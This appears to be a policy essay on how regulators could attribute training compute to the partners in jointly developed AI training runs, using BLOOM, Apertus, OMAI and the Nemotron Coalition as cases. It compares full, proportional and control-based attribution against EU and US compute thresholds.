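# Attributing compute for jointly developed AI training runs

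## Training compute, thresholds and the problem of shared runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use it to decide which models and companies are subject to special duties. They set an amount, called a compute threshold, and whoever exceeds it may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous capabilities or report serious incidents.

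Attributing training compute is simple when one company trains one model on its own machines. For some models, though, one organisation pays, another supplies the chips, a third runs the training, and one or more of them keep the result. A joint run is a training run to which two or more independent organisations contribute money, chips, staff, data or direction under an agreement. The partners may agree on exactly how many operations the run took and still disagree about who those operations should be attributed to.

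### How to count training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind used in training. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten times as much compute as a run of 10^25.

A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, in which case the chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through the calculation for one Nvidia A100, an older AI processor with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week and would need some 10,000 years to reach 10^26, which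 is why large training runs use tens of thousands of chips at once.

Developers usually estimate the total in one of two ways. The first starts from the model. A model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts step by step; their final values are the model weights, which together make up the trained model. The training text comes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. For every token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). It then works backward from the error to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again. Two operations plus four makes six, so

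C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text, and arrive at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, notably the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, but this matters little for current models. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, applies the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and gets 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. For models that pass each token through only part of the network, P must be the number of parameters active for each token.

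The second way starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed the chips reach. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a rounded peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

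The two estimates are close when all the inputs are known, and they usually differ by less than a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. The Commission accepts either estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is within 30% of the true figure.

In a joint run, the choice of method affects whether compute can be divided among the partners. The formula based on parameters and tokens requires facts known to the model's designers, and it gives a single total that doesn't show who supplied what. The hardware formula requires facts known to whoever owns or rents the chips. Because it adds up compute across machines, the total can be split by owner if every owner keeps records, but each owner can log only its own machines. Erben and colleagues warn that hardware-based measurement is difficult when part of the work happens on equipment the developer can't access. Their warning concerns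 closed models reached over the internet, but a partner's data centre may pose much the same problem.

Definitions also differ on which operations count toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a broad mass of data, because later adjustment (fine-tuning) usually added about 1% in the cases they knew of. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discarded, but it excludes safety testing and failed experiments. California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other "material modifications", according to Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. The broader definitions now fit practice better. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based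 AI policies* puts pre-training at 90–99% of the total when the EU drafted its law, and describes how developers have since come to rely much more on the later phases.

### Why regulators use it

Regulators would like to know how dangerous a model is before anyone can use it. Compute is a rough substitute that they can measure early. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink fairly regularly as the compute used to train it increases, a relationship known as a scaling law. Models that predict better also tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm when they are misused or fail.

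Training compute predicts a model's prediction error more reliably than prediction error predicts what the model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could have predicted that jump from a smooth curve of prediction errors.

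Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. It tracks cost too, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities, which could not pay for a run of that size. Joint runs weaken this last advantage somewhat, since a university can take part in a run it could not have afforded alone.

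Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold brings a model to the regulator's attention, and closer tests then determine what precautions it needs. The filter still misses some models that warrant scrutiny, and it probably misses more each year as developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier.

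### The thresholds in use

The EU's AI Act uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with more compute than this normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose the figure because it is typical of models with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

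The upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is set in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk. Its provider (roughly, whoever puts the model on the market under its own name) must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would catch many older models that are unlikely to pose such risks.

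US states have started at that higher figure. California's 2025 law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates (companies under common control), exceeded $500 million in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains. New York's RAISE Act follows California's law on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10^26, but President Trump revoked it on entering office.

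### Measuring and attributing

Everything so far has been about measuring how much compute a model took. Improving the formulas above will not help with attribution, which is the separate task of deciding whose compute it was.

How much attribution a rule requires depends on what it measures. The EU's upper threshold applies to each model's total training compute, so a regulator needs that total and the name of a party to hold responsible. Identifying the right party can be hard when several organisations contributed, but nobody has to divide the FLOP among them. The same is true of California's law, because its second test applies to the organisation's revenue rather than its compute.

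Other rules add up an organisation's compute. Some proposals apply to cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Erben and colleagues suggest that, to find undeclared training runs, these companies might have to identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute, much as banks have to identify their clients. Such a rule counts compute by customer, but a provider sees only accounts and chip-hours, and may not know which model they serve or who else is contributing to it. If three partners rent their machines separately, the rule has to specify whether each customer's total includes only its own rental or the whole run.

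The same difficulty arises when a rule counts compute by developer. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses, broken down by workload, so that outsiders can check how much goes into making models more capable. Suppose two companies plan to use the same model, and one pays for a workload for it that runs on the other's chips. The workload could be recorded in either company's database, in both, or split between them, and the published figures would depend on which method was used.

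So a rule that counts by model can do without attributing compute, as long as it names someone to bear the duties. A rule that counts by customer or by developer cannot give a result for a joint run until someone has decided how to attribute it. There are three main ways to do so:

- Full attribution counts all of a joint run's compute toward every participant.
- Proportional attribution divides the compute among the participants by share, so that the parts add up to the whole.
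- Control-based attribution counts all of the compute toward the party or parties that control the weights.

A participant is an organisation whose part in the run is large enough to count under the rule in question. A firm that only sold cables to the partners would presumably not qualify. Control of the weights is the practical and legal power to copy, modify, release, deploy or withhold them.

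### A running example

In a hypothetical case, company A, company B and university C agree to train a model together, using 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. A supplies 50% of the compute, B 30% and C 20%. Under their agreement, A will hold the weights when training ends, and A alone will decide what happens to them. The rule counts compute by developer and has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. None of the three has any other compute that the rule would count.

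Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP (6 × 10^12 × 3 × 10^13). The run would need about 53,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, assuming a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation. That would be large by the standards of late 2026, with more compute than the runs behind most of the year's Claude models.

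| Rule | Counted toward A | Counted toward B | Counted toward C | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | A, B and C |
| Proportional attribution | 0.9 × 10^26 | 0.54 × 10^26 | 0.36 × 10^26 | None |
| Control-based attribution | 1.8 × 10^26 | 0 | 0 | A only |

Every row shows the same run and the same measurement. Under a rule that counted compute by model, the run would have been over the threshold regardless of the shares.

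Measurement error could move only one of the nine entries across the threshold. A's proportional share is 10% below 10^26, well within the 30% margin that the Commission allows in its own estimates, so a more careful count of the same run might put A above the threshold. B and C are too far below it for that to happen, and the full total of 1.8 × 10^26 would stay above it even if the estimate were 30% too high.

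## Who takes part in a joint run, and in what role

A company that trains a model alone pays for the run, employs the engineers, decides when to stop and keeps the weights. It may rent its chips, but otherwise there is little reason to treat these as separate roles. In a joint run, different organisations can fill them, so an attribution rule has to specify which roles matter. The example of A, B and C gave each partner's share of the compute and specified that A would hold the weights. All three were assumed to be participants, but whether they were depends on what else each of them did.

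### The roles and what they give their holders

A joint run can separate seven roles:

- The funder pays for the run, in cash or in kind.
- The host owns or operates the computer. Sometimes one organisation owns the machine and another runs it.
- The operator carries out the training. It starts the job, watches the prediction errors and restarts the job after a failure.
- A supplier provides software or data.
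- The coordinator directs the partners' work and acts for them toward outsiders.
- The commissioning party orders the model and sets out what it should do, but may build none of it.
- The holder of the weights controls the trained model.

The operator knows most about the run. It has the parameter and token counts as well as the chip logs, so it can estimate the training compute from either. The host can log chip-hours and power draw but often can't tell which model they were used for. Funders and commissioning parties know whatever their contracts oblige the others to report, and the developers of a free software library may never hear of the run. The coordinator may know little about the machines, but it may be the only party with a full list of participants, which a regulator would probably want first.

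The host can cut off the machines and the operator can halt the job, both within minutes. A funder can usually only withhold its next payment, which is no longer possible once it has paid in full. A commissioning party can cancel its order, though the operator might then finish the model and keep it. A data supplier can refuse to provide data before training, but it is mostly too late once the model has trained on it. Whether the coordinator can stop anything depends on the agreement.

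Controlling a model's weights requires both practical access and legal rights to them, and it is possible that no party has both while a run is under way. During training, the weights are stored on the host's disks and the operator works with them daily, so either could copy them without having any right to. A commissioning party may have full rights to the weights but no copy until delivery.

### BLOOM

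BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022 by the open research collaboration BigScience, came from an unusually well-documented joint run. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, trace the project to conversations among three people in late 2020 and early 2021. Thomas Wolf came from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Stéphane Requena came from GENCI, the French agency that owns the public supercomputer Jean Zay, and Pierre-François Lavallée from IDRIS, the centre that operates it for the national research organisation CNRS. They first asked what Jean Zay's nearly 2,700 graphics processors (GPUs) could offer AI research and soon settled on a very large language model, so the computer's owner and operator helped choose the goal.

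The project then applied for a public grant of computing time. Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) puts the grant's value at an estimated €3 million. The grant made GENCI and CNRS funders as well as hosts, because they gave time on their own machine. It also gave them some influence over the timetable. Akiki and colleagues report that the computer's availability set the deadline for the training data, and that groups whose work depended on one another had to work in parallel.

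It is hard to say how many people took part in BigScience, even though the project tried to be open about its workings. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 1,200 people registered and that hundreds contributed directly to something the project released. Akiki and colleagues map 308 people with at least one traced contribution, living in 38 countries. Hugging Face counts more than 1,000 researchers from over 250 institutions and 70 countries. These figures vary several-fold depending on whether one counts sign-ups, traced contributors or their institutions. The model's documentation (BigScience, 2022) describes all collaborators as volunteers or as people who had an agreement with their employer.

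The volunteers worked in 30 groups on subjects such as data, engineering and law. The group chairs held a call every two weeks, and the project made decisions by consensus, after addressing the concerns of people who were affected or had relevant expertise. BigScience was nominally its own coordinator, but Hugging Face largely filled that role, and most of the discussion took place on the company's messaging system. GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022) credits Hugging Face with initiating the project, and Analytics India Magazine describes it as also leading the collaboration.

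The training software, Megatron-DeepSpeed, combined two published tools, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. The companies seem to have done a little more than publish code, since the BLOOM paper credits Mohammad Shoeybi and Jeff Rasley, lead authors on the papers that introduced the two tools, among its engineers. It also credits Requena and Lavallée.

The final run lasted from 11 March to 6 July 2022 and used 384 Nvidia A100 chips. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens, so

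C ≈ 6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports 1,082,990 GPU-hours for the run, which can be used to check the model formula's result. At the A100's peak speed, those hours would come to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the formula's result implies that the chips averaged about 32% of their peak. This is within the usual range, but below the 50% that the engineers reached in their fastest configuration. A host that had only the chip-hours and assumed 50% would have estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than one and a half times the formula's result.

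BLOOM is relevant here because of how the project was organised, not because of its size. By the formula, its training used about four times the compute of the EU's lower threshold and about a twenty-sixth of the upper one.

The final run was also less than a third of the project's computing. Luccioni and colleagues count 3.46 million GPU-hours for all of BigScience's experiments, including a trial model with 104 billion parameters, several smaller models and evaluation. Other hosts provided some of this computing. Hugging Face supplied computers for development and for part of the training of the smaller BLOOM models, while the cloud company CoreWeave and the research group EleutherAI donated computing for many of the evaluations. A rule that counts only the final run would leave out these contributions, while a rule that counts development work would require someone to identify them.

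BigScience released the weights in July 2022 under a licence with 13 restrictions on use. Anyone who accepts the terms can download and build on the model free of charge. The collaboration could have withheld the weights before the release, but it has had no practical way to do so since.

### More recent arrangements

Apertus, a family of Swiss language models from 2025, had a smaller and more conventional set of partners. The three leads came from two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, CSCS, provided its machine, Alps. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 17 times as much as BLOOM and two-thirds of 10^25 FLOP.

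CSCS provided substantial engineering support as well as access. Its engineers worked around a fault in the chip drivers, dealt with an operating system bug that was crashing machines, and tuned the system until it could sustain training on 4,096 GPUs. They could also hold back updates on the machines reserved for the run while updating the rest of Alps. The paper lists more than a dozen CSCS staff as contributors or advisers. However, CSCS is a unit of ETH Zurich, so a rule that counts only independent organisations would give two main partners instead of three.

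In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), a project led by Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle that trains open models. NSF said it would contribute $75 million and the chip company NVIDIA $77 million. CPS-VO's *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models* describes NVIDIA's part as "technology, resources, and expertise", so at least some of it is in kind. Four universities have co-principal investigators on the project.

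The award supports a research programme rather than a single run, which makes attribution harder than it was for BLOOM. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that the project's new cluster, deployed and managed with Cirrascale Cloud Services, came online in May 2026. It also lists several models that the project had already supported. One of them, MolmoPoint, came out in March, so it evidently owed something to the award but can hardly have trained on the new cluster. To attribute any of MolmoPoint's compute to NSF or NVIDIA, someone would need records linking the award to particular runs. They would also have to decide how to treat experiments, since Ai2 estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort.

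Companies also develop models with each other. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced the Nemotron Coalition, whose members include Mistral AI, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab (SiliconANGLE, 2026). For its first project, NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral are to build a base model, which others can adapt by further training. According to NVIDIA, the model will train on NVIDIA's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, and then serve as the basis of its Nemotron 4 family. The other members are to contribute data, evaluations and expertise to the later phases. NVIDIA is therefore host, co-developer and future user. The plan is to share the model openly, but that doesn't settle which company can delay the release or change the model beforehand.

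Models with similar names can involve quite different divisions of labour. Mistral produced Mistral-Nemotron, and NVIDIA optimised the existing model. On *mistral-nemotron*, the page where it offers the model, NVIDIA says that it neither owns nor developed the model. Optimising a finished model to run well on particular chips is a service to its developer. If that were all NVIDIA did, there would be little reason to count the training compute toward NVIDIA.

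### Ventures that build data centres

Some of the largest partnerships in AI do not train models. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 as a venture to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Because the venture supplies computing capacity, its partners have to agree on sites, power and money, but not on what a model should learn or who should have it after training.

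Computing capacity counts as training compute only when somebody uses it to train a model. A data centre with the 53,000 H100 chips from the earlier example could perform about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at the same 40% utilisation, but some of that might go to answering users' questions and the rest to training models for several customers. If a rule counted all of it toward the owners, a pension fund with a stake in the building could pass 10^26 FLOP without training any model. It seems better to treat such a venture as a host and consider each run there separately.

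An investor in the venture still has a part in a particular model's run if it also gets the model's weights or helps to design the model, regardless of its shares in the building. OMAI falls between the two kinds of venture because one award pays for a cluster and also supports the models.

### Who should count as a participant

Under one workable test, an organisation takes part in a run if it helped to design, direct or carry out that particular run, or if it gets the weights, or access to them, on terms that the public does not get. In either case its contribution must be substantial, which will sometimes be a matter of judgement.

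An ordinary cloud provider is not a participant under this test, even if it supplies every chip. It can switch the machines off, but it would do that to any customer who stopped paying, and it gets only rental fees from the run. If the power to stop a run were enough, the large cloud companies would be participants in most runs on rented chips. Their compute totals would then reflect how many customers they had more than what they could build.

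Partners could disguise their contributions as rentals, so a regulator would have to look at what the compute provider receives in return. A price well below the market rate, early access to the model or a share of its revenue would all suggest that the provider is a partner.

In the example, if B merely rented its machines to A at the going rate, B no longer counts as a participant. Its 30% of the compute is added to A's contribution, which rises from 50% to 80%. Under proportional attribution, reclassifying B raises A's count from 0.9 × 10^26 to 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP, which passes the threshold, even though the run and the attribution rule are the same.

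A single BigScience volunteer is a poor target for attribution for almost the opposite reason. Each volunteer had a say in the project but got the model on the same terms as everyone else, and the run would have gone ahead without any one of them. Their employers are no better a target. The BLOOM paper acknowledges Airbus, Renault and Ubisoft, among many others, for supporting members of their staff, but it would be odd to treat a carmaker as an AI developer because five of its employees took part. Still, the volunteers together did much of the work, so some organisation has to be responsible for it. The coordinator is the natural choice, at least when it knows who the contributors are. It may not know this if the run takes place over the internet with anonymous contributors.

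Coordinators and commissioning parties should therefore normally count as participants. A company that specifies a model, pays for it and takes delivery has shaped the run and obtained the result, even if it supplied none of the staff or chips.

A funder's role depends more on the conditions attached to its money than on the amount. A foundation that supports open research and leaves the choice of model to the researchers has not directed a run. NSF is a harder case because its award to Ai2 is a cooperative agreement, which US agencies use when they expect to be substantially involved in the work. But an agency can be involved in a research facility without helping to design each model. NVIDIA contributes expertise to the same project, and would be closer to a participant in any run where its staff helped with the training.

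Hosts vary most. GENCI and CNRS count in BLOOM's case because their people helped conceive the project and worked on its engineering, and not because they owned or ran the machine. CSCS probably counts too, though cloud companies also tune their systems for large customers, and it is not obvious where good service ends and joint work begins. A centre that awards computer time through a routine competition and then leaves the winners to it would be much like a landlord that charges nothing. (Some laws exempt universities or public consortia from duties, but that is separate from whether they took part.)

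An operator should count as a participant even when it works for a fee, since it carries out the training and learns how to do it again. An exception may be justified under rules concerned only with who possesses a dangerous model, because a contractor that hands over the weights and deletes its own copy is in much the same position as a company that only rents out the hardware.

Most suppliers should not count as participants. Anyone could download Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and publishing a tool doesn't make a company part of every run that uses it. The tools' developers also helped BigScience, but the paper credits them without giving their hours, so it is hard to call NVIDIA's or Microsoft's contribution substantial. Nemotron Coalition members who provide data would have a stronger claim to be participants if they received the weights before the public did.

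The holder of the weights counts as a participant almost by definition. If the model is openly released, as BLOOM was, "holder" has to mean whoever controlled the weights before the release, because it would make no sense to attribute the training compute to everyone who later downloads a copy.

The table applies the test to the four cases. "Unclear" marks points on which more than one reading is possible.

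| | BLOOM | Apertus | Ai2's models under OMAI | NVIDIA–Mistral base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | French state (computer time), Hugging Face, contributors' employers | EPFL and ETH Zurich (staff), CSCS (computer time) | NSF and NVIDIA; NVIDIA's split between cash and kind unclear | Unclear |
| Host | GENCI as owner, IDRIS (CNRS) as operator of the machine | CSCS | Ai2 with Cirrascale, for the new cluster | NVIDIA |
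| Operator | BigScience engineers with IDRIS | EPFL and ETH Zurich with CSCS | Ai2 | NVIDIA and Mistral; division of work unclear |
| Supplier | NVIDIA and Microsoft (software), volunteers (data) | NVIDIA (software) | NVIDIA (technology) | Other coalition members (data, evaluations) |
| Coordinator | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | EPFL and ETH Zurich | Ai2 | Unclear |
| Commissioning party | None apart from the partners | None apart from the partners | Unclear how far NSF specifies the models | Possibly NVIDIA, for Nemotron 4 |
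| Holder of the weights before release | BigScience | The project's partners | Ai2 | Unclear; open release planned |
| Participants under the test | Hugging Face, GENCI, CNRS | EPFL, ETH Zurich (including CSCS) | Ai2; NVIDIA and the universities in some runs, perhaps | NVIDIA and Mistral; other members unclear |

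## Counting the whole run toward every participant

Once the participants in a joint run are known, the simplest rule is to count the whole run toward each of them. Under this rule, full attribution, an organisation's count is

T = S + J₁ + J₂ + …

where S is the compute of the models it trained alone, and J₁, J₂ and so on are the full totals of the joint runs it took part in. Its own share of those runs doesn't enter the formula. A partner that supplied 5% of the chips gets the same addition as one that supplied 80%.

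An organisation's count is therefore never smaller than the largest run it took part in. Adding up the counts of different organisations can overstate the total compute, because a run with three participants is counted three times. In the running example, the three counts add up to 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, three times what the chips performed.

### The argument and its premises

The argument for full attribution has three premises:

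1. What a model can do depends on the compute of the whole run, not on one party's part of it.
2. Each participant gains the model, or the knowledge needed to make one.
3. A run should not escape a threshold because more parties joined it.

The first premise is hard to dispute if compute predicts capability at all. A model trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP is the same model whether one company paid for it or three did. C supplied 0.36 × 10^26 FLOP, but no model trained with only that amount exists for anyone to test or misuse. The premise assumes that the run produces a single model. If the partners pooled their chips to train three separate models with 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP each, the premise would give no reason to add the three amounts together, even if one contract covered all three models.

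Full attribution satisfies the third premise, the rule against avoidance, because the counts of A, B and C stay the same if company D joins the run. They would fall if the rule divided the compute among the participants. But counting the whole run toward A alone would also satisfy this premise. Together, the first and third premises show only that some participant must answer for all 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The conclusion that every participant must do so depends on the second premise, which I think is the weakest of the three.

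When partners release a model openly, as BigScience did with BLOOM, anyone can get it, so access to the model can't distinguish participants from non-participants.

In the running example, only A gets the weights, and what B and C gain depends on the work they did. If B's engineers ran the training, they know which data and settings worked and how to recover from failures, so B could probably repeat the run. But B contributed 30% of the computing, or about 16,000 of the 53,000 chips, and on those alone the same run would take 333 days instead of 100. On C's chips it would take 500 days. If B did repeat the run alone, the new run would count toward B under any of the three attribution rules. B's knowledge may therefore justify watching B earlier, but it hardly justifies making B test a model it doesn't have.

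Influence over the run is a better reason to include some participants. An organisation that helps direct a run can insist on precautions even if it will never hold the weights. For instance, it can refuse to continue until the operator has tested an intermediate version. The second premise is more plausible if it says that each participant gains the model, gains the knowledge or has a say in how the run proceeds. That version also covers commissioning parties and coordinators. It suggests that participants' duties should differ, since a partner with influence can ensure that tests happen, but only a partner with a copy of the weights can keep that copy secure.

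Full attribution also has a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the second premise. If A goes bankrupt or moves out of the regulator's reach, B and C are still responsible for the run. The partners also gain little by naming the least regulated among them as the official developer.

### Several developers or one

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the fullest support for this approach in the literature. They propose seven principles for accounting for the cost and compute of AI development, and want standards that are hard to game, that don't discourage responsible efforts to reduce risk, and that companies in different jurisdictions can apply consistently. Under their definition, a "developer" can be several legal entities in a formal partnership, which is expressly meant to stop companies from avoiding a threshold by splitting a project among themselves.

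They add that detailed standards must still deal with crowdsourced and federated work. In a crowdsourced project, many people each contribute a little data or computing. In a federated one, each party trains on data that it keeps to itself and shares only the resulting changes to the model. If full attribution treated every contributor to such a project as a participant, someone who lent a home computer for a weekend would be assigned the compute for the whole run, which is absurd. The participation test avoids this by focusing on the coordinator, but some federated projects may lack a coordinator with much authority.

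Casper and co-authors' definition treats the partners as one developer with one compute total, whereas full attribution treats them as several developers, each with its own total. Both approaches put the same runs over the threshold when a rule applies to each run separately, but they can give different results when a rule adds up a developer's runs.

Suppose the threshold is still 10^26 FLOP, but A, B and C's joint run took only 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose also that A had trained another model alone with 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and B had trained one alone with 0.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

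| Approach | Totals (× 10^26 FLOP) | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run counted toward each participant | A 1.1, B 0.9, C 0.8 | A |
| Partnership as one developer, joint run only | Partnership 0.8, A 0.3, B 0.1 | None |
| Partnership as one developer, with all its members' runs | Partnership 1.2 | The partnership |

Calling the partners one developer doesn't determine which of the last two rows applies. Under US securities law, investors generally have to disclose their holdings when they own more than 5% of a class of a listed company's shares. When several investors act as a group, the law treats them as a single person and adds up all their holdings, according to a letter from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation. For example, under staff guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator, a group that takes on a new member with more than 2% of the shares has in effect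 acquired that member's shares.

Applied to compute, this would mean that when a company joined a partnership, all its earlier training runs would be pooled with its partners'. That seems a mistake, because people who own shares in the same company can combine their votes, but two separately trained models don't become one more capable model when their developers sign an agreement. The first premise supports counting the whole joint run toward each partner, but not pooling their other runs.

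Securities law is more useful on whether the definition should require a "formal" partnership. A definition that covers only formal partnerships gives companies a reason to cooperate without a formal agreement. The SEC staff look at what investors do. In an answer added in November 2026, they say that investors do not become a group merely by negotiating a share purchase together, perhaps through a shared lawyer, if they decide independently whether to take part. Other understandings or concerted actions over the shares might make them a group, depending on the facts. By the same reasoning, companies that bargained together for cheaper chips and then trained their own models would not be partners in a run, while companies that designed a model together would be, whatever they called the arrangement.

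### Objections

Some funders and hosts never get the model. The participation test already excludes companies that only rented out machines, but under full attribution its result decides whether a company is counted for the whole run or none of it. If B persuades the regulator that it only rented out its chips, its count falls from 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to zero.

Another complaint is that the regulator would receive several reports on the same run. With the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, one partner could report 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and another 2.3 × 10^26, and an official might mistake these for reports on two different models.

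One filing could cover all the partners. Members of a shareholder group can already choose between separate filings and a joint one, according to the SEC. A related rule on shareholder nominations, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a joint statement to name everyone it covers, give the required information about each of them and include their written agreement to file together. Each remains responsible for filing on time. The operator or coordinator of a joint run could file in the same way, and would update the filing when a partner left.

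The partners can share one filing for facts about the run, and they would not need to test the same model three times. But if A and B both hold copies of the weights, each has to secure its own copy, because A's precautions don't protect the one on B's disks.

A more serious problem is that this rule could deter small partners. University C might have to meet the same duties as a large AI company because it supplied a fifth of the computing, and its lawyers might well advise it to stay out. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by making duties depend on size as well as compute, as California does with its revenue test. C's count would still be 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, but most of the duties would fall on its larger partners. Treating the partners as separate developers helps protect C's exemption. If they were one developer, a regulator might add their revenues together, and C would lose the exemption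 because of A's revenue.

If every partner is small, an exemption for small organisations would leave no one responsible for the duties. This would probably be rare at 10^26 FLOP because of the cost. The run in the example would use about 127 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $250 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Few groups of small organisations could pay that themselves, but a government could pay it for them, much as France gave BigScience its computing time. The law could prevent this by requiring one partner, such as the coordinator, to take on the duties regardless of its size.

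A small non-profit that tests a model for dangerous capabilities during training has arguably helped carry out the run. Counting the run toward the non-profit would discourage the kind of work that Casper and co-authors want accounting standards to leave alone. A sensible rule would exclude organisations that contribute only safety testing, especially as the EU already leaves such testing out of a model's training compute.

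The last objection is that full attribution inflates totals, which is true for statistics. If two companies entered the same joint run in the compute databases that Dean and Larsen propose, anyone adding up the industry's compute would count it twice. Giving every run an identifier would fix this, since statisticians could then count each run once.

Inflation matters less when a count only triggers a closer look, because an overcount may lead to an unnecessary check, while an undercount can hide a run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of cloud companies in AI regulation, notes that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single workload, even when the provider doesn't know what the workload is. But if the customer is part of a joint run on several providers' machines, its own usage is too low to bound the run. C's account would show 0.36 × 10^26 FLOP,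 a fifth of the run. Full attribution restores the upper bound, as long as somebody discloses the rest of the run.

But inflation can trigger duties by itself if a rule adds up runs. Suppose a company joins ten runs of 0.12 × 10^26 FLOP each and supplies a tenth of the compute for each. Its count is 1.2 × 10^26, above the threshold of 10^26, although it supplied only 0.12 × 10^26 in total and none of the ten models comes close to the threshold. If the rule is meant to find dangerous models, it would be better to compare the threshold with the largest single run than with the sum.

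### Joint controllers in EU data protection law

Under EU law, several organisations can already be responsible for the same activity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most of its duties on the controller, which is whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. When two or more organisations determine these together, Article 26 makes them joint controllers. For example, research institutes that pool patient data for a study they designed together would be joint controllers.

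The GDPR requires joint controllers to agree on who does what and to make the essence of this arrangement available to the people whose data they process (EUR-Lex). Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, regardless of the arrangement. It is not yet clear whether joint controllers must publish the essence online or may supply it on request, and a German court has put that question to the EU's Court of Justice (PPC Land, 2026). For joint training runs, supplying it on request would not be enough, because a regulator can't request an agreement about a run it doesn't know about.

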